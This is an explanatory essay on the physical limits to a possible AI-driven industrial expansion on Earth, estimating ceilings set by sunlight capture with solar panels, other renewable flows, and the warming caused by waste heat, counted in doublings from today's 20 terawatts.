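# Physical limits to industrial growth on Earth: sunlight, waste heat, land and materials

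## Energy flows, doublings and the idea of a ceiling

Earth's energy balance, land and materials limit how much industry the planet can support. Scientists have written about these limits since at least the 1960s, mostly as a problem for the distant future, because world energy use tends to grow by only a few percent a year. Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in the subject. If machines could do all the work in an economy, including making more machines, industry might double every year or faster, and limits that seemed centuries away could be reached in little more than a decade.

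A *ceiling* is the highest level of industrial activity that a stated physical limit, or a stated tolerance for climate change, allows. Power, the rate of energy use, is the most convenient measure of that activity because every industrial process uses energy, nearly all of that energy ends up as heat, and sunlight can be measured in the same units. A terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts, the full output of about a thousand large power stations. A petawatt (PW) is a thousand terawatts.

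### How much power humanity uses

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) gives the world's energy supply for 2025 as 600.31 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), an average of 19.0 terawatts (TW) over the year. That total covers only commercially traded fuels, so it leaves out the firewood that households gather themselves. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which counts solid bioenergy, arrived at 655 exajoules, or 20.8 TW, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). Twenty terawatts lies between the two and is a convenient baseline.

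Both totals measure *primary power*, the rate at which energy enters the economy, before conversion losses. A coal plant loses most of its fuel's energy through the cooling tower, and a car engine wastes at least as large a share. Ember, the think tank that works with the Energy Institute on the review, estimates that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat.

*Delivered power*, the electricity that reaches users averaged over day and night, is smaller still. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts electricity consumption for 2025 at 28,600 terawatt-hours, an average of 3.3 TW. Power stations generated more, 32,402 terawatt-hours or 3.7 TW, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*; the grid and the stations use up most of the difference. Electricity made up only 23% of the energy that final users consumed, according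 to the IEA's latest outlook, as reported in Down To Earth's *COP31*. The rest reaches them mainly as fuel.

It makes sense to start from the larger, primary figure because wasted energy and delivered energy both end up as heat. The energy that a power station wastes warms the surroundings at once, and the energy it delivers does so a little later, after running a motor or a lamp. The physicist Tom Murphy, who worked through the arithmetic of energy growth on his blog Do the Math, treats the conversion as complete. The exceptions he could think of were light beamed into space and energy used to lift things, such as ore out of a mine, and he considered the second a very minor part of the budget.

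The Energy Institute now counts solar panels, wind turbines and dams by the electricity they generate, but counts a nuclear reactor by its heat, which it assumes is three times the electrical output. When a country replaces coal plants with solar panels, its primary power therefore falls even if its factories get the same electricity. A petawatt from panels would run perhaps two or three times as much industry as a petawatt from coal, so counting doublings from 20 TW of mostly fossil supply somewhat understates how far a solar-powered economy could grow.

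### The natural flows

Sunlight is by far the largest energy flow on Earth. At the Earth's distance from the sun, it carries about 1,361 watts through each square metre that faces it, and the Earth presents a disc of 1.275 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so about 174 PW reaches the top of the atmosphere. The researcher Carl Shulman uses a rounded figure of 2 × 10¹⁷ watts in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview. Clouds, air and ground reflect about 30% of the sunlight, as Do the Math notes, which leaves some 122 PW for the planet to absorb. How much of that industry could collect depends partly on solar panels, which convert only part of the light that falls on them.

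Photosynthesis captures only about a tenth of one percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Ecologists commonly estimate that the world's plants and algae fix around 100 billion tonnes of carbon a year, after subtracting what they burn to stay alive. At roughly 40 kilojoules per gram of carbon, that is about 130 TW. Humanity's 20 TW is already about a sixth of that.

Heat from the Earth's interior is weaker still. Geophysicists usually put the total at about 47 TW, which is less than a tenth of a watt per square metre. On Do the Math, Murphy puts geothermal and tidal energy at only "a few terawatts apiece". His geothermal figure is well below the usual estimate of the total flow, though perhaps closer to what people could collect. Neither amount could support an industry many times larger than today's.

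Adding these flows together does not give a larger energy budget, because wind, rivers and plants all run on the same sunlight, and fossil fuels are sunlight stored long ago. An energy source's effect on the climate depends on whether the Earth would have absorbed the energy anyway. A solar panel mostly uses sunlight that would have been absorbed anyway, before it turns to heat. Coal, oil, gas and uranium release *added heat*, which the Earth would not otherwise have received, and they supply about 17 of the 19 TW in the Energy Institute's count.

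### Counting in doublings

Growth that compounds is easiest to count in doublings. If P is the present level of power use and C is the ceiling, the number of doublings between them is

n = log₂(C / P).

Take a ceiling of 1 PW. From 20 TW, successive doublings lead to 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 TW, and the next one would overshoot to 1,280. The answer must lie between five and six, and the formula gives log₂(50) = 5.6. A ceiling of 2 PW is one doubling further off, at 6.6, and 6 PW is 8.2 away. Applied to the natural flows, the formula gives this:

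| Flow | Power | Per square metre of the Earth's surface | Doublings from 20 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human primary power | 20 TW | 0.04 W | 0 |
| Heat from the Earth's interior | about 47 TW | 0.09 W | 1.2 |
| Photosynthesis, net | about 130 TW | 0.25 W | 2.7 |
| Sunlight absorbed | 122 PW | 240 W | 12.6 |
| Sunlight at the top of the atmosphere | 174 PW | 340 W | 13.1 |

The number of doublings depends on the logarithm of the ceiling, so even a large error in the ceiling changes the count by only a few doublings. If someone sets the ceiling at 1 PW and the true value is 10 PW, the tenfold error adds log₂(10), or about 3.3, which moves the count from 5.6 doublings to 9.0. The choice of baseline matters even less. Starting from the 3.3 TW of delivered electricity would add 2.6 doublings, and the gap between the two official totals for primary power is equivalent to about an eighth of a doubling.

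Whether a ceiling is 1 PW or 10 PW matters much more if growth is slow than if it is very fast. For an industry that doubles every year, this tenfold difference changes when it reaches the ceiling by 3.3 years. At the 2.3% annual growth that Do the Math assumes, the difference is a century.

Doublings are also useful for quickly checking other people's claims. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from the institute Forethought, mentions room for world energy use to rise by three to four orders of magnitude, or 10 to 13.3 doublings. Starting from 20 TW, the top of that range would be 200 PW, more than all the sunlight that reaches the planet.

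For comparison, the Energy Institute reports that energy demand has grown six-fold over the past 75 years, or 2.6 doublings averaging 29 years each. The world economy grew 14-fold in the same period, or 3.8 doublings, so each doubling of output took well under a doubling of energy. A ceiling on power is therefore a somewhat loose ceiling on output. It is probably tighter for an economy that mostly makes steel, concrete and machines than for one that sells haircuts and software, and an economy focused on expanding itself would be closer to the first kind.

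### Why a robot economy could grow fast

Today's economy would have little use for twice as many factories next year, because it would lack the workers to staff them. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) bases its case on this shortage (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost). Companies can manufacture lathes, trucks and power stations but not workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. In a *robot economy*, where machines do all the work, companies can manufacture workers too, and output can go into expanding capacity of every kind. In a toy model, a stock of machines K produces aK of new goods a year, a share s of those goods goes into new machines, and a fraction d of the old machines wears out. The stock then grows at the rate sa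 − d, however large it already is. With a fixed workforce, a falls as extra machines stand idle, and growth stalls. With robots, a can hold steady until land, materials or heat limit production.

Binder's own calculation replaces the single number a with US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and gives a doubling time of roughly a year. Davidson and Hadshar point out that it is enough if a set of factories, including those that make parts for other factories' machines, can together reproduce the whole set, so no individual robot has to be able to copy itself.

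Jobs that resist automation could stop growth before it reaches a physical ceiling. Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in twenty, machines could do the other nineteen, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. If power use grew in proportion, it would stop at about 400 TW after 4.3 doublings, short of even a 1 PW ceiling. Binder thinks that by then someone will probably have automated the remaining tasks too, so growth could continue.

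Growth also depends on whether anyone would want so much industry. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or more than 3.3 doublings. Most of the doublings needed to reach the higher ceilings would come after that, so demand would have to come from something beyond ordinary comfort, perhaps new kinds of luxury or rivalry between states and companies that fear falling behind. Binder thinks the rivalry would be strong enough to keep most output going into further growth.

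### What physics forbids, what people could survive, what they would accept

Writers on this subject can mean very different things by "the limit". In the strictest sense, a ceiling is the most that physics allows. Solar panels on the Earth cannot collect more than the 174 PW of sunlight that arrive, whatever the technology. Industry powered by nuclear fusion has no such fixed ceiling. Instead, each level of power use corresponds to a temperature, because the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space and must become hotter to radiate more. Do the Math calculates that after some 1,400 years of growth at 2.3% a year, human power use would match the sun's output, and the Earth's surface would have to be hotter than the sun's because it is so much smaller.

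The planet would become uninhabitable long before that. Shulman's interview with 80,000 Hours refers to this ceiling when it describes waste heat as the limit that is hardest to engineer around. The ceiling depends on what bodies and crops can tolerate as much as on physics. Machines could in principle keep working on an Earth too hot for people, so this ceiling restrains industry only while somebody who needs a habitable planet controls that industry.

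The limit set by what people would tolerate is lower still, and no calculation can settle it. Fossil fuel is a present-day example. Binder observes that climate effects ultimately limit how much of it an economy can burn, rather than the amount of coal and gas in the ground. One degree of warming from waste heat would kill far fewer people than ten degrees, but many governments might still refuse it. They might also object to covering every desert with solar panels.

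Binder doubts that such a refusal would hold. He argues that if one state bans the robots, the factories will be built in a neighbouring state that allows them, and that neighbour will soon be vastly richer. Shulman, talking to 80,000 Hours, concedes that rich countries have become good at blocking construction, such as housing in New York and San Francisco. But he points to the speed of building in China and Dubai, and does not expect the blocking to survive much larger payoffs. Heat makes the problem harder in one respect, because a country that holds back still gets a share of the warming from those that do not. A ceiling of tolerance needs agreement among most of the large industrial powers, so anyone who uses one to forecast where growth will stop is also forecasting that they will agree.

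### From waste heat to automated industry

Mikhail Budyko, a Soviet climatologist, was among the first to see waste heat as a global problem. In the 1960s he warned that if energy use kept growing exponentially, the heat it released would become a major influence on the world's climate within a century or two. Sebastian von Hoerner, a German radio astronomer with an interest in extraterrestrial civilisations, considered the same limit in the 1970s when he asked how long a growing technological society could stay on one planet.

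Such extrapolations seemed more plausible then than they might now, because oil consumption had been rising by 7.8% a year, fast enough to double in a little over nine years. The oil shock of 1973 cut that growth to 2.2%. The Energy Institute calculates that at the earlier rate, the world would have reached its 2025 level of oil use by the mid-1980s. As growth slowed and carbon dioxide proved to be a much nearer danger, waste heat became something of a curiosity. Murphy returned to it on Do the Math in 2011 to show that endless growth is absurd. He calculated that continued growth would take about 400 years to bring energy use up to the total sunlight reaching the Earth's surface.

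The idea of an economy that reproduces itself has separate origins. The economist Wassily Leontief developed tables of the trade between industries in the 1930s, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out the fastest rate at which an economy that makes all its own inputs could grow. As Binder recounts, military planners later used Leontief's method to study how quickly industry could mobilise for war. Human labour was still the only input that factories could not produce.

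In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman combined the two subjects by describing a machine economy that copies all its own components and is limited by the Earth's capacity to shed heat. Murphy had expected energy growth to slow because the human population would level out. He thought this was the strongest objection to his own premise, which he said on Do the Math he would enjoy shredding. The objection does not apply to a workforce made in factories, which has no such reason to level out.

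## How much sunlight industry could capture

To grow a hundredfold without releasing much added heat, a robot economy would have to run mostly on solar panels. Only a small part of the 174 PW of sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere could become electricity for factories. The rest is absorbed or reflected by the air, falls on oceans or between rows of panels, or is lost in the solar cells and batteries. Published estimates of how much power could remain range from about 6 PW to more than 20 PW.

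### From space to the ground

Night covers half of the Earth at any moment, and towards the poles sunlight arrives at a slant and spreads over more ground. These two effects reduce the 1,361 watts per square metre that reach the top of the atmosphere to a quarter, or 340, averaged over the Earth's surface and the year. Clouds and air reflect about 75 of those watts into space and absorb about 80 more. Climate scientists usually estimate that about 185 watts per square metre reach the surface, or 94 PW for the planet.

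That is well below the 122 PW of sunlight that the Earth absorbs, because the air absorbs a substantial part of it before it can reach panels on the ground.

Oceans cover 71% of the Earth's surface, so the 149 million square kilometres of land receive only about 27 PW of sunlight. Land averages about 184 watts per square metre, almost the same as the sea, but the central Sahara gets around 270 and northern Europe perhaps 115.

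### What a cell can convert

A solar cell is made of a semiconductor, in which a photon (a particle of light) can free an electron if its energy is at least the material's *band gap*. Photons with less energy pass through unused, and any energy a photon has beyond the gap turns to heat. A larger gap reduces the heat loss but lets more photons pass through. The best compromise, according to *A Markov Chain Approach for Defining the Fundamental Efficiency Limits* (2016), is a gap of 1.33 electronvolts.

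Even a perfect solar cell with one light-absorbing layer, or *junction*, can convert at most 33.5% of sunlight into electricity, according to *Photonic Design* (2013). Silicon, the material in nearly all panels, has further unavoidable losses, and a paper cited in *Highlights of mainstream solar cell efficiencies in 2025* puts its limit at 29.4%.

A *tandem* cell stacks two junctions. The upper layer, which has the larger gap, absorbs high-energy photons and lets lower-energy ones through to the lower layer, so less energy turns to heat. *Designing III-V Multijunction Solar Cells on Silicon* (2013) calculates a limit of 42.2% for the best possible pair of materials and 41.9% for a pair with silicon at the bottom. Binder uses 46%, from an older calculation. Such limits vary by a few percentage points depending on the assumed spectrum of sunlight and how much light the cell re-emits.

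Each additional junction raises efficiency by less than the one before. For three-junction cells that include silicon, *Designing III-V Multijunction Solar Cells on Silicon* gives an efficiency limit of 47.2%. A cell with infinitely many junctions would reach about 68% in ordinary sunlight. Lenses or mirrors could raise that to about 87%, but they focus only the direct beam and lose most of the light scattered by clouds and haze, so they help least in places that are often cloudy.

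Silicon solar cells have little efficiency left to gain. *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency* (Bellini, 2026) reports a cell from the Chinese manufacturer Longi that reaches 96% of silicon's theoretical limit. Finished panels, called modules, are slightly less efficient than bare cells because their frames, glass and wiring reduce output. The best large silicon module converts 26.4% of sunlight to electricity, according to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026). Longi sells one that converts 25.2%, according to PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*.

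Tandem cells have more room to improve. Those built on silicon usually add a perovskite, one of a family of crystals that manufacturers can deposit as a film less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The 35.5% efficiency in PV Tech's headline is the record for a small cell of this kind. pv magazine lists 29.4% for a perovskite-silicon module of 1.7 square metres, and 34.4% for a three-junction module of less than a tenth of a square metre, the highest for any module that does not concentrate sunlight.

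More efficient solar cells can't raise the ceiling very far. Going from a 25% module to the 68% limit would multiply output by 2.7, or 1.4 doublings. An industry that doubles every year would use up that gain in about 17 months.

### A plastic film over all the land

Binder's estimate is based on a solar panel that nobody makes yet, a plastic film containing two perovskite layers and weighing about 100 grams per square metre, including staples. Machines would unroll it over the ground much as farmers lay plastic mulch. Binder chose such a flimsy design for speed. Most of the material in today's panels is there to help them survive decades outdoors, and an industry that doubles every few months doesn't need panels that last that long.

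At a sunny site, the ground receives an average of 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The film converts 25% of that under test conditions, in which the cell stays at 25 °C. Outdoors it does worse, because it runs hotter, gathers dust, receives light of a slightly different colour and loses some current in its own wiring. Binder allows for all this with a *performance ratio* of 0.8:

200 W/m² × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 W/m².

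Over 149 million square kilometres this comes to 6 PW, or 8.2 doublings from today's 20 TW.

Probably more than half of the world's land gets less than 200 watts per square metre, but the deserts bring the land average up to 184 watts. At that average, the film yields 37 watts per square metre, and the total falls from 6 PW to 5.5 PW. Greenland and Antarctica are dim as well as icy, and leaving them out lowers the total to about 5 PW. Together, these two corrections amount to about a quarter of a doubling. Leaving room for farms, forests and cities, which are competing uses for most of the remaining land, would lower the total much further.

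Binder's 25% efficiency is easy to defend for the ceiling itself, since Longi already sells a silicon panel that good. It is harder to defend for the film, for which Binder starts from laboratory cells of 28% and expects modules to reach 22 to 25%. pv magazine lists a perovskite module of 0.08 square metres at 22.1%, but one of 0.72 square metres at only 19.3%. Both have a single junction, so tandems should do better, but the figures also show how much efficiency perovskites still lose when scaled up from a tiny cell to a usable sheet.

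The film also has to last a year. According to Xinhua's *Solar cell developed by China sets world efficiency record* (2026), a flexible cell that combines a perovskite with an organic layer has a certified efficiency of 28.04% and kept 90% of its initial output after 625 hours of continuous light. Binder's site receives as much light in a year as 1,750 hours of full-strength sun. If the test used full-strength light, the cell received as much light as it would in a little over four months in the field, but without any rain or hail. A one-year film therefore looks plausible but undemonstrated. If it fails, industry could cover the same land with silicon and reach about the same ceiling more slowly.

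### What solar farms produce now

Real solar farms produce far less than 40 watts per square metre. *Observation-Based Solar and Wind Power Capacity Factors and Power Densities* (Miller and Keith, 2018) found an average of 5.4 watts per square metre for 1,150 American solar plants in 2016.

Newer measurements are about twice as high. Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, traced the outlines of American plants and combined the areas with data on output. Their medians for 2019 convert to about 12.5 watts per square metre for plants with fixed panels and 11 for plants whose panels follow the sun. Part of the difference is real progress. They found that median output per area rose by 33% for fixed panels and 25% for tracking ones from 2011 to 2019. The rest probably comes from how each study drew the boundary of a plant.

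Older assessments of the world's solar potential give a range that contains both results. *An assessement of global energy resource economic potentials* (2012) estimates that replacing a one-gigawatt coal plant that runs 80% of the time takes between 50 and 500 square kilometres of panels, which is equivalent to 1.6 to 16 watts per square metre.

Bare ground accounts for most of the gap between 11 and 40. The tracking plants in Bolinger and Bolinger's sample have a rated capacity of about 59 watts per square metre of land, and a typical panel of the time was rated at around 190 watts per square metre of its own surface. So panels covered a little under a third of the ground at those plants. By the same calculation, fixed panels covered a little under half.

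Developers leave these gaps between rows because panels cost more than land. A shaded row wastes expensive equipment, and the problem grows with latitude because shadows are longer. *The rise of U.S. photovoltaics* (Fujita, Hoen and colleagues, 2025) found that capacity per area varies substantially with latitude, mounting type and previous land use. If land became scarce and panels nearly free, developers would move the rows closer together, which would raise output per square metre of ground but lower output per panel.

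Some panels also collect light on their backs, which can raise a single panel's efficiency above the usual limits. *A Markov Chain Approach for Defining the Fundamental Efficiency Limits* calculates this effect for ground that reflects 30% of the light. If land were scarce, most of the gain would disappear, because panels packed edge to edge would leave no sunlit ground to reflect light onto their backs.

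If all land produced as much power per square metre as an American solar farm with tracking panels did in 2019, the world would get 1.6 PW. That is 6.4 doublings from 20 TW, about two fewer than the 6 PW from Binder's film would allow. The lower figure is based on the kind of farm that today's prices encourage, while 6 PW is closer to what physics allows.

### Night, winter and distance

Binder's 40 watts is the panel's output. Factories that run at night would receive less, because batteries lose some of the energy they store. In an idealised day with twelve hours of sun, about two-thirds of the panels' output has to pass through a battery to supply a load that draws constant power day and night.

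The energy lost by storing power for the night depends on the battery. Binder's design uses iron-air cells, which store energy by turning iron ore into metal and release it by letting the metal rust. The ore is almost free, but the cells charge at about 1.55 volts and discharge at about 1.0, and with some smaller losses they return only 55% of the energy put in. A steady load would receive about 70% of what the panels produce. Lithium-ion batteries, which return 85 to 90%, would raise that share to more than 90%, but Binder estimates that they need ten times as much material per unit of energy stored. Factories could also run only by day, but their machines would be idle half the time.

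Solar-powered industry would find it harder to get through a northern winter than through a night. Britain gets about a tenth as much sunlight in December as in June, and batteries sized to last overnight cannot make up the difference. Northern industry would have to build many more panels than it needs in summer, make fuel in the bright months, or import power from the south. Importing would lose fairly little energy, since high-voltage lines lose about 3% per thousand kilometres and a little more in the converter stations at each end. Because of the winter shortfall, northern land is less useful to industry than its average yearly sunlight suggests.

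The table carries the sunlight from space to a steady load, ignoring the seasons:

| Step | Share kept | Power left |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the atmosphere | | 174 PW |
| Clouds and air | 54% | 94 PW |
| Land only | 29% | 27 PW |
| Conversion in the panel | 25% | 6.9 PW |
| Heat, dust and wiring | 80% | 5.5 PW |
| Gaps between panels | 100% for a continuous film, 31% at the spacing of tracking farms | 5.5 PW or 1.7 PW |
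| Storage in iron-air batteries | 70% | 3.8 PW or 1.2 PW |
| Transmission over 1,000 km | 95% | 3.6 PW or 1.1 PW |

So the continuous film would deliver about 3.6 PW to its users, about a thousand times current electricity use and 180 times current primary power use.

### Panels at sea

The oceans receive about 67 PW of sunlight at the surface. Panels that converted 20% of it after all outdoor losses would yield another 13 PW, for a world total of about 19 PW before storage and transmission. Adding the oceans would thus allow about 1.8 more doublings, which would take 22 months for an industry that doubled every year. Murphy's calculation for the same step, which assumes perfect panels, gives 55 more years of growth at 2.3% a year.

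Builders already float solar panels on reservoirs and ponds, where the water is calm and cools the cells, at a modest extra cost. The open ocean is much rougher. Waves flex the joints, salt corrodes the wiring, algae and barnacles grow on the floats, and most of the seabed is several kilometres down, which makes anchoring difficult. The first ocean sites would probably be in equatorial seas where high waves and strong winds are rare, such as those around Indonesia.

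At present there is little reason to build floating solar farms, because land is a small part of the cost of solar power. That would change in an economy that had already filled the deserts with panels. Developers will build floating platforms once they cost less per square metre than land, and robots would presumably make platforms cheaper along with everything else. Factories could float beside the panels and use the power there, or ships could carry away fuel made on the spot, with further energy losses.

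Covering the whole ocean with panels would also leave nearly all marine plant life in the dark. The full 13 PW is therefore a physical limit, well above what anyone who values living seas would accept.

### Why the published totals differ

Murphy estimates that solar panels covering all land would produce 7,000 TW, or 7 PW. He multiplies the sunlight that reaches the Earth by the 70% that the planet absorbs, the 28% of the globe that he counts as land, and a panel efficiency of 20%. Binder's 25% and 0.8 also multiply to 20%, so the two estimates differ mainly in the amount of sunlight per square metre. Murphy's method gives about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre of land because it includes light that the atmosphere absorbs. Binder's 200 watts is closer to the land average of 184.

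Shulman's estimate is larger and rougher. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he supposes that industry captures 5 or 10% of the 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, which is 10 to 20 PW. He rounds this to a million watts per person, compared with about 2,400 watts today. A million watts could run 50,000 computers that each use 20 watts, as a human brain does, or 10,000 robots that each use as much power as a human body.

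Shulman has in mind very efficient panels, or some other source that comes close to what the Earth can sustain. With panels that deliver 20% of the sunlight they receive, the lower end of his range would require covering all the land and about a third of the ocean, and the upper end would require slightly more than the whole planet's surface. The 3.6 PW in the table above would give each person about 440,000 watts, so the abundance he describes would still be possible with panels only on land.

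Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy capture around 3,000-fold. The ceiling this implies depends on whether the multiple applies to primary power or to electricity. Applied to primary power of 20 TW, it gives 60 PW, almost two-thirds of the sunlight that reaches land and sea, which would take near-perfect panels on every square metre of the planet. If the baseline is the electricity people use today, the ceiling is 10 PW, in line with the lower end of Shulman's range. Electricity seems the better reading, because the paper uses the figure to scale up the electricity that AI chips consume.

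| Estimate | Basis | Power | Doublings from 20 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking farms of 2019 | 11 W/m² on all land | 1.6 PW | 6.4 |
| Binder | 40 W/m² on all land | 6 PW | 8.2 |
| Murphy | 20% of absorbed sunlight, land only | 7 PW | 8.5 |
| Shulman | 5 to 10% of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere | 10 to 20 PW | 9.0 to 10.0 |
| Davidson and colleagues | 3,000 times today's electricity | 10 PW | 9.0 |
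| Davidson and colleagues | 3,000 times today's primary power | 60 PW | 11.6 |

Apart from the last row, the estimates differ mostly in how much of the planet people would cover with panels, and less in panel efficiency. For land alone, 5 to 6 PW of panel output is a reasonable upper figure with technology that exists or nearly exists. Climatic and political problems would arise long before panels covered all the land.

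### Wind, rivers, plants, tides and the Earth's heat

Other renewable sources add little at this scale. For 430 onshore wind plants in 2016, Miller and Keith give a corrected average power density of 0.90 watts per square metre, a sixth of their figure for solar farms. Turbines at that density on all land would produce about 130 TW. Even this is optimistic, because turbines slow the wind for others behind them, and the largest plants in the sample had the lowest power densities. However, towers and roads occupy little of a wind farm, so panels or crops can share the ground.

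Floating turbines could capture wind energy over much of the ocean, where winds are stronger and steadier than on land. But the atmosphere turns only around 1,000 TW of solar heat into wind, and turbines could never capture all of it without stopping the wind.

Rivers could supply much less. Capturing all the energy they release as they flow downhill would yield roughly 5 TW, and dams already supply about 0.5 TW. The tides dissipate less than 4 TW, most of it in places where no one could build a barrage.

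Plants cover most of the land but use light poorly. Wild land plants fix about 50 billion tonnes of carbon a year, according to Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*, which equates this to 120 TW of sunlight. The plant matter retains about 65 TW, half of what all plants and algae store. Burning all of each year's wild growth would provide 1.7 doublings over present power use, but would destroy nearly every ecosystem on land. Binder's film would produce the same 65 TW on 1.6 million square kilometres of sunny ground, about the area of Mongolia.

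Even if people could collect all 47 TW of heat flowing from the Earth's interior, adding it to all the land's wind, rivers, tides and wild plant growth would bring the total to only about 250 TW, less than a twentieth of what the film could produce. The rock itself stores far more heat, and deep wells could draw on it much faster than the interior replaces it. A geothermal plant that did this would, like a nuclear plant, draw on a large store of energy and release added heat. Because turbines run inefficiently on heat from warm rock, most of that heat would escape without doing any work.

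## How much waste heat the Earth can shed

Nuclear reactors, fusion plants and deep geothermal wells do not need sunlight, so an industry powered by them could in principle grow past the 5 to 6 PW that solar panels on land might produce. Waste heat would limit that growth, because the Earth has to warm up to radiate more heat into space. Each petawatt of added heat would eventually warm the planet by about 1.5 °C.

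### Why energy ends as heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Do the Math gives two examples in reply to a reader who asked about this. A moving car stirs the air into eddies, which break into smaller ones until friction turns their motion into heat, and hammering a nail into wood warms the nail. Computing also turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, because a processor's output holds almost none of that energy.

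Industry stores some energy in the things it makes. Turning iron ore into iron takes at least 7 megajoules per kilogram, which the metal stores until it rusts. The world smelts about 1.4 billion tonnes a year, so new iron stores energy at a rate of about a third of a terawatt, less than 2% of human power use. A robot economy that put most of its output into new machines might store a somewhat larger share. But steelworks use about three times as much energy as the metal stores, and shaping, moving and running the machines takes a good deal more.

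The Earth has almost nothing around it to warm by contact, so it can cool only by radiating. At its temperature, nearly all of the radiation is infrared. According to Do the Math, the Earth emits as much energy as it absorbs to within 1%, even now that greenhouse gases are warming the planet.

### The simple formula

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a warm surface radiates. Each square metre emits σT⁴ watts, where T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius above absolute zero, so that 0 °C is 273 K) and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use the law to balance the energy that reaches a planet's surface against the energy that leaves it:

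S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴.

Here S is the sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, 1,361 watts per square metre, and A is the Earth's albedo, the share of sunlight it reflects, about 0.3. Dividing by 4 averages the sunlight over the Earth's surface and the year. Q is the added heat, averaged over the Earth's surface, and τ is the share of the surface's radiation that in effect escapes through the greenhouse gases.

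With no added heat, the left side is 238 watts per square metre. If all the surface's radiation escaped (τ = 1), the surface temperature would be 255 K, or −18 °C. The actual average is about 288 K, or 15 °C, at which the surface emits 390 watts per square metre, so τ is 238/390, or 0.61.

Solving for the temperature gives

T = 288 × (1 + Q/238)^¼.

Because temperature depends on the fourth root of the heat that the Earth must shed, adding 1% to that heat raises the Earth's absolute temperature by only a quarter of a percent, or 0.7 °C. One petawatt spread over the Earth's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres is 1.96 watts per square metre, which by the formula causes 0.6 °C of warming.

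### Why the real warming would be larger

Warming changes the atmosphere and the Earth's reflectivity, which the formula assumes are constant. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, and water vapour is a greenhouse gas, so τ falls as the planet warms. Snow and ice melt and expose darker ground and sea, which lowers A. Clouds also change, in ways that are still hard to predict with climate models. Together, these effects, called *feedbacks*, amplify the warming.

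Each degree of warming lets the Earth shed about 1.3 more watts per square metre, compared with 3.3 if there were no feedbacks. Feedbacks therefore make the planet warm about two and a half times as much to shed the same added heat.

A better method is to treat waste heat as a radiative forcing, a change in the Earth's energy balance, and multiply it by the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming per unit of forcing:

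warming = forcing × sensitivity.

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air produces a forcing of about 4 watts per square metre, the figure used in climate scientist Tobis's blog post *Limits to Clean Energy* (2008). Climate scientists' usual best estimate is that the doubling eventually causes 3 °C of warming, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. This implies a sensitivity of 0.75 °C of eventual warming for each watt per square metre of forcing, with a likely range of about 0.6 to 1.0 °C.

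| Added heat | Doublings from 20 TW | Forcing (W/m²) | Warming by the simple formula | Warming with feedbacks (likely range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 500 TW | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 °C | 0.7 °C (0.6 to 1.0) |
| 1 PW | 5.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 °C | 1.5 °C (1.2 to 2.0) |
| 2 PW | 6.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 °C | 2.9 °C (2.5 to 3.9) |
| 4 PW | 7.6 | 7.8 | 2.3 °C | 5.9 °C (4.9 to 7.8) |
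| 6 PW | 8.2 | 11.8 | 3.5 °C | 8.8 °C (7.4 to 11.8) |

So 2 PW of waste heat has about the same effect as doubling carbon dioxide. These are final temperatures, which the planet would reach only after a delay because the oceans warm slowly. Any greenhouse warming would add to them. The last two rows are rough, and probably too low, because in many climate models the climate becomes more sensitive as it warms.

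A watt of waste heat may not warm the planet by exactly as much as a watt of forcing from carbon dioxide, since the heat enters at the surface and mostly on land. Balbi and Lingam check their formula against a climate simulation by the atmospheric scientist Mark Flanner. With 1.2 watts per square metre of waste heat over the United States and western Europe, those regions warmed by 0.44 to 0.54 °C in the simulation, while the formula gives 0.36 °C at the low end. The comparison can't settle the global figure, because winds carry some of the heat out of a warmed region, which wouldn't reduce the warming if the same heat were released everywhere.

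### How small the effect is today

If everyone used as much energy as Americans do, humanity would need just under 80 TW, which would produce only 0.15 watts of waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. Today's 20 TW produces 0.04 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam compare this with a greenhouse forcing of 2.7 watts per square metre, about 70 times as much. Flanner's estimate of waste heat is lower, at 0.028 watts per square metre, and Skeptical Science's *Waste heat vs greenhouse warming* compares it with a greenhouse forcing of 2.9.

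Oxford's Environmental Change Institute reports a higher figure from a newer study, which attributes about 3% of the current rate of warming to direct heat. The amount of heat is much the same, but the study compares it with the Earth's present energy imbalance, which is only about 1 watt per square metre because the planet has already warmed enough to radiate away most of the greenhouse forcing. According to the institute, 25 years of heat from human activity have added about as much energy as one year of greenhouse warming.

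### Which energy adds heat

The table applies only to added heat, which fusion plants would release just as coal and uranium do. Solar panels on the ground add little, though dark panels on bright ground absorb some light that the ground would have reflected back to space. Wind turbines and dams add none, because the energy they use would have turned to heat anyway through friction in the air or a river.

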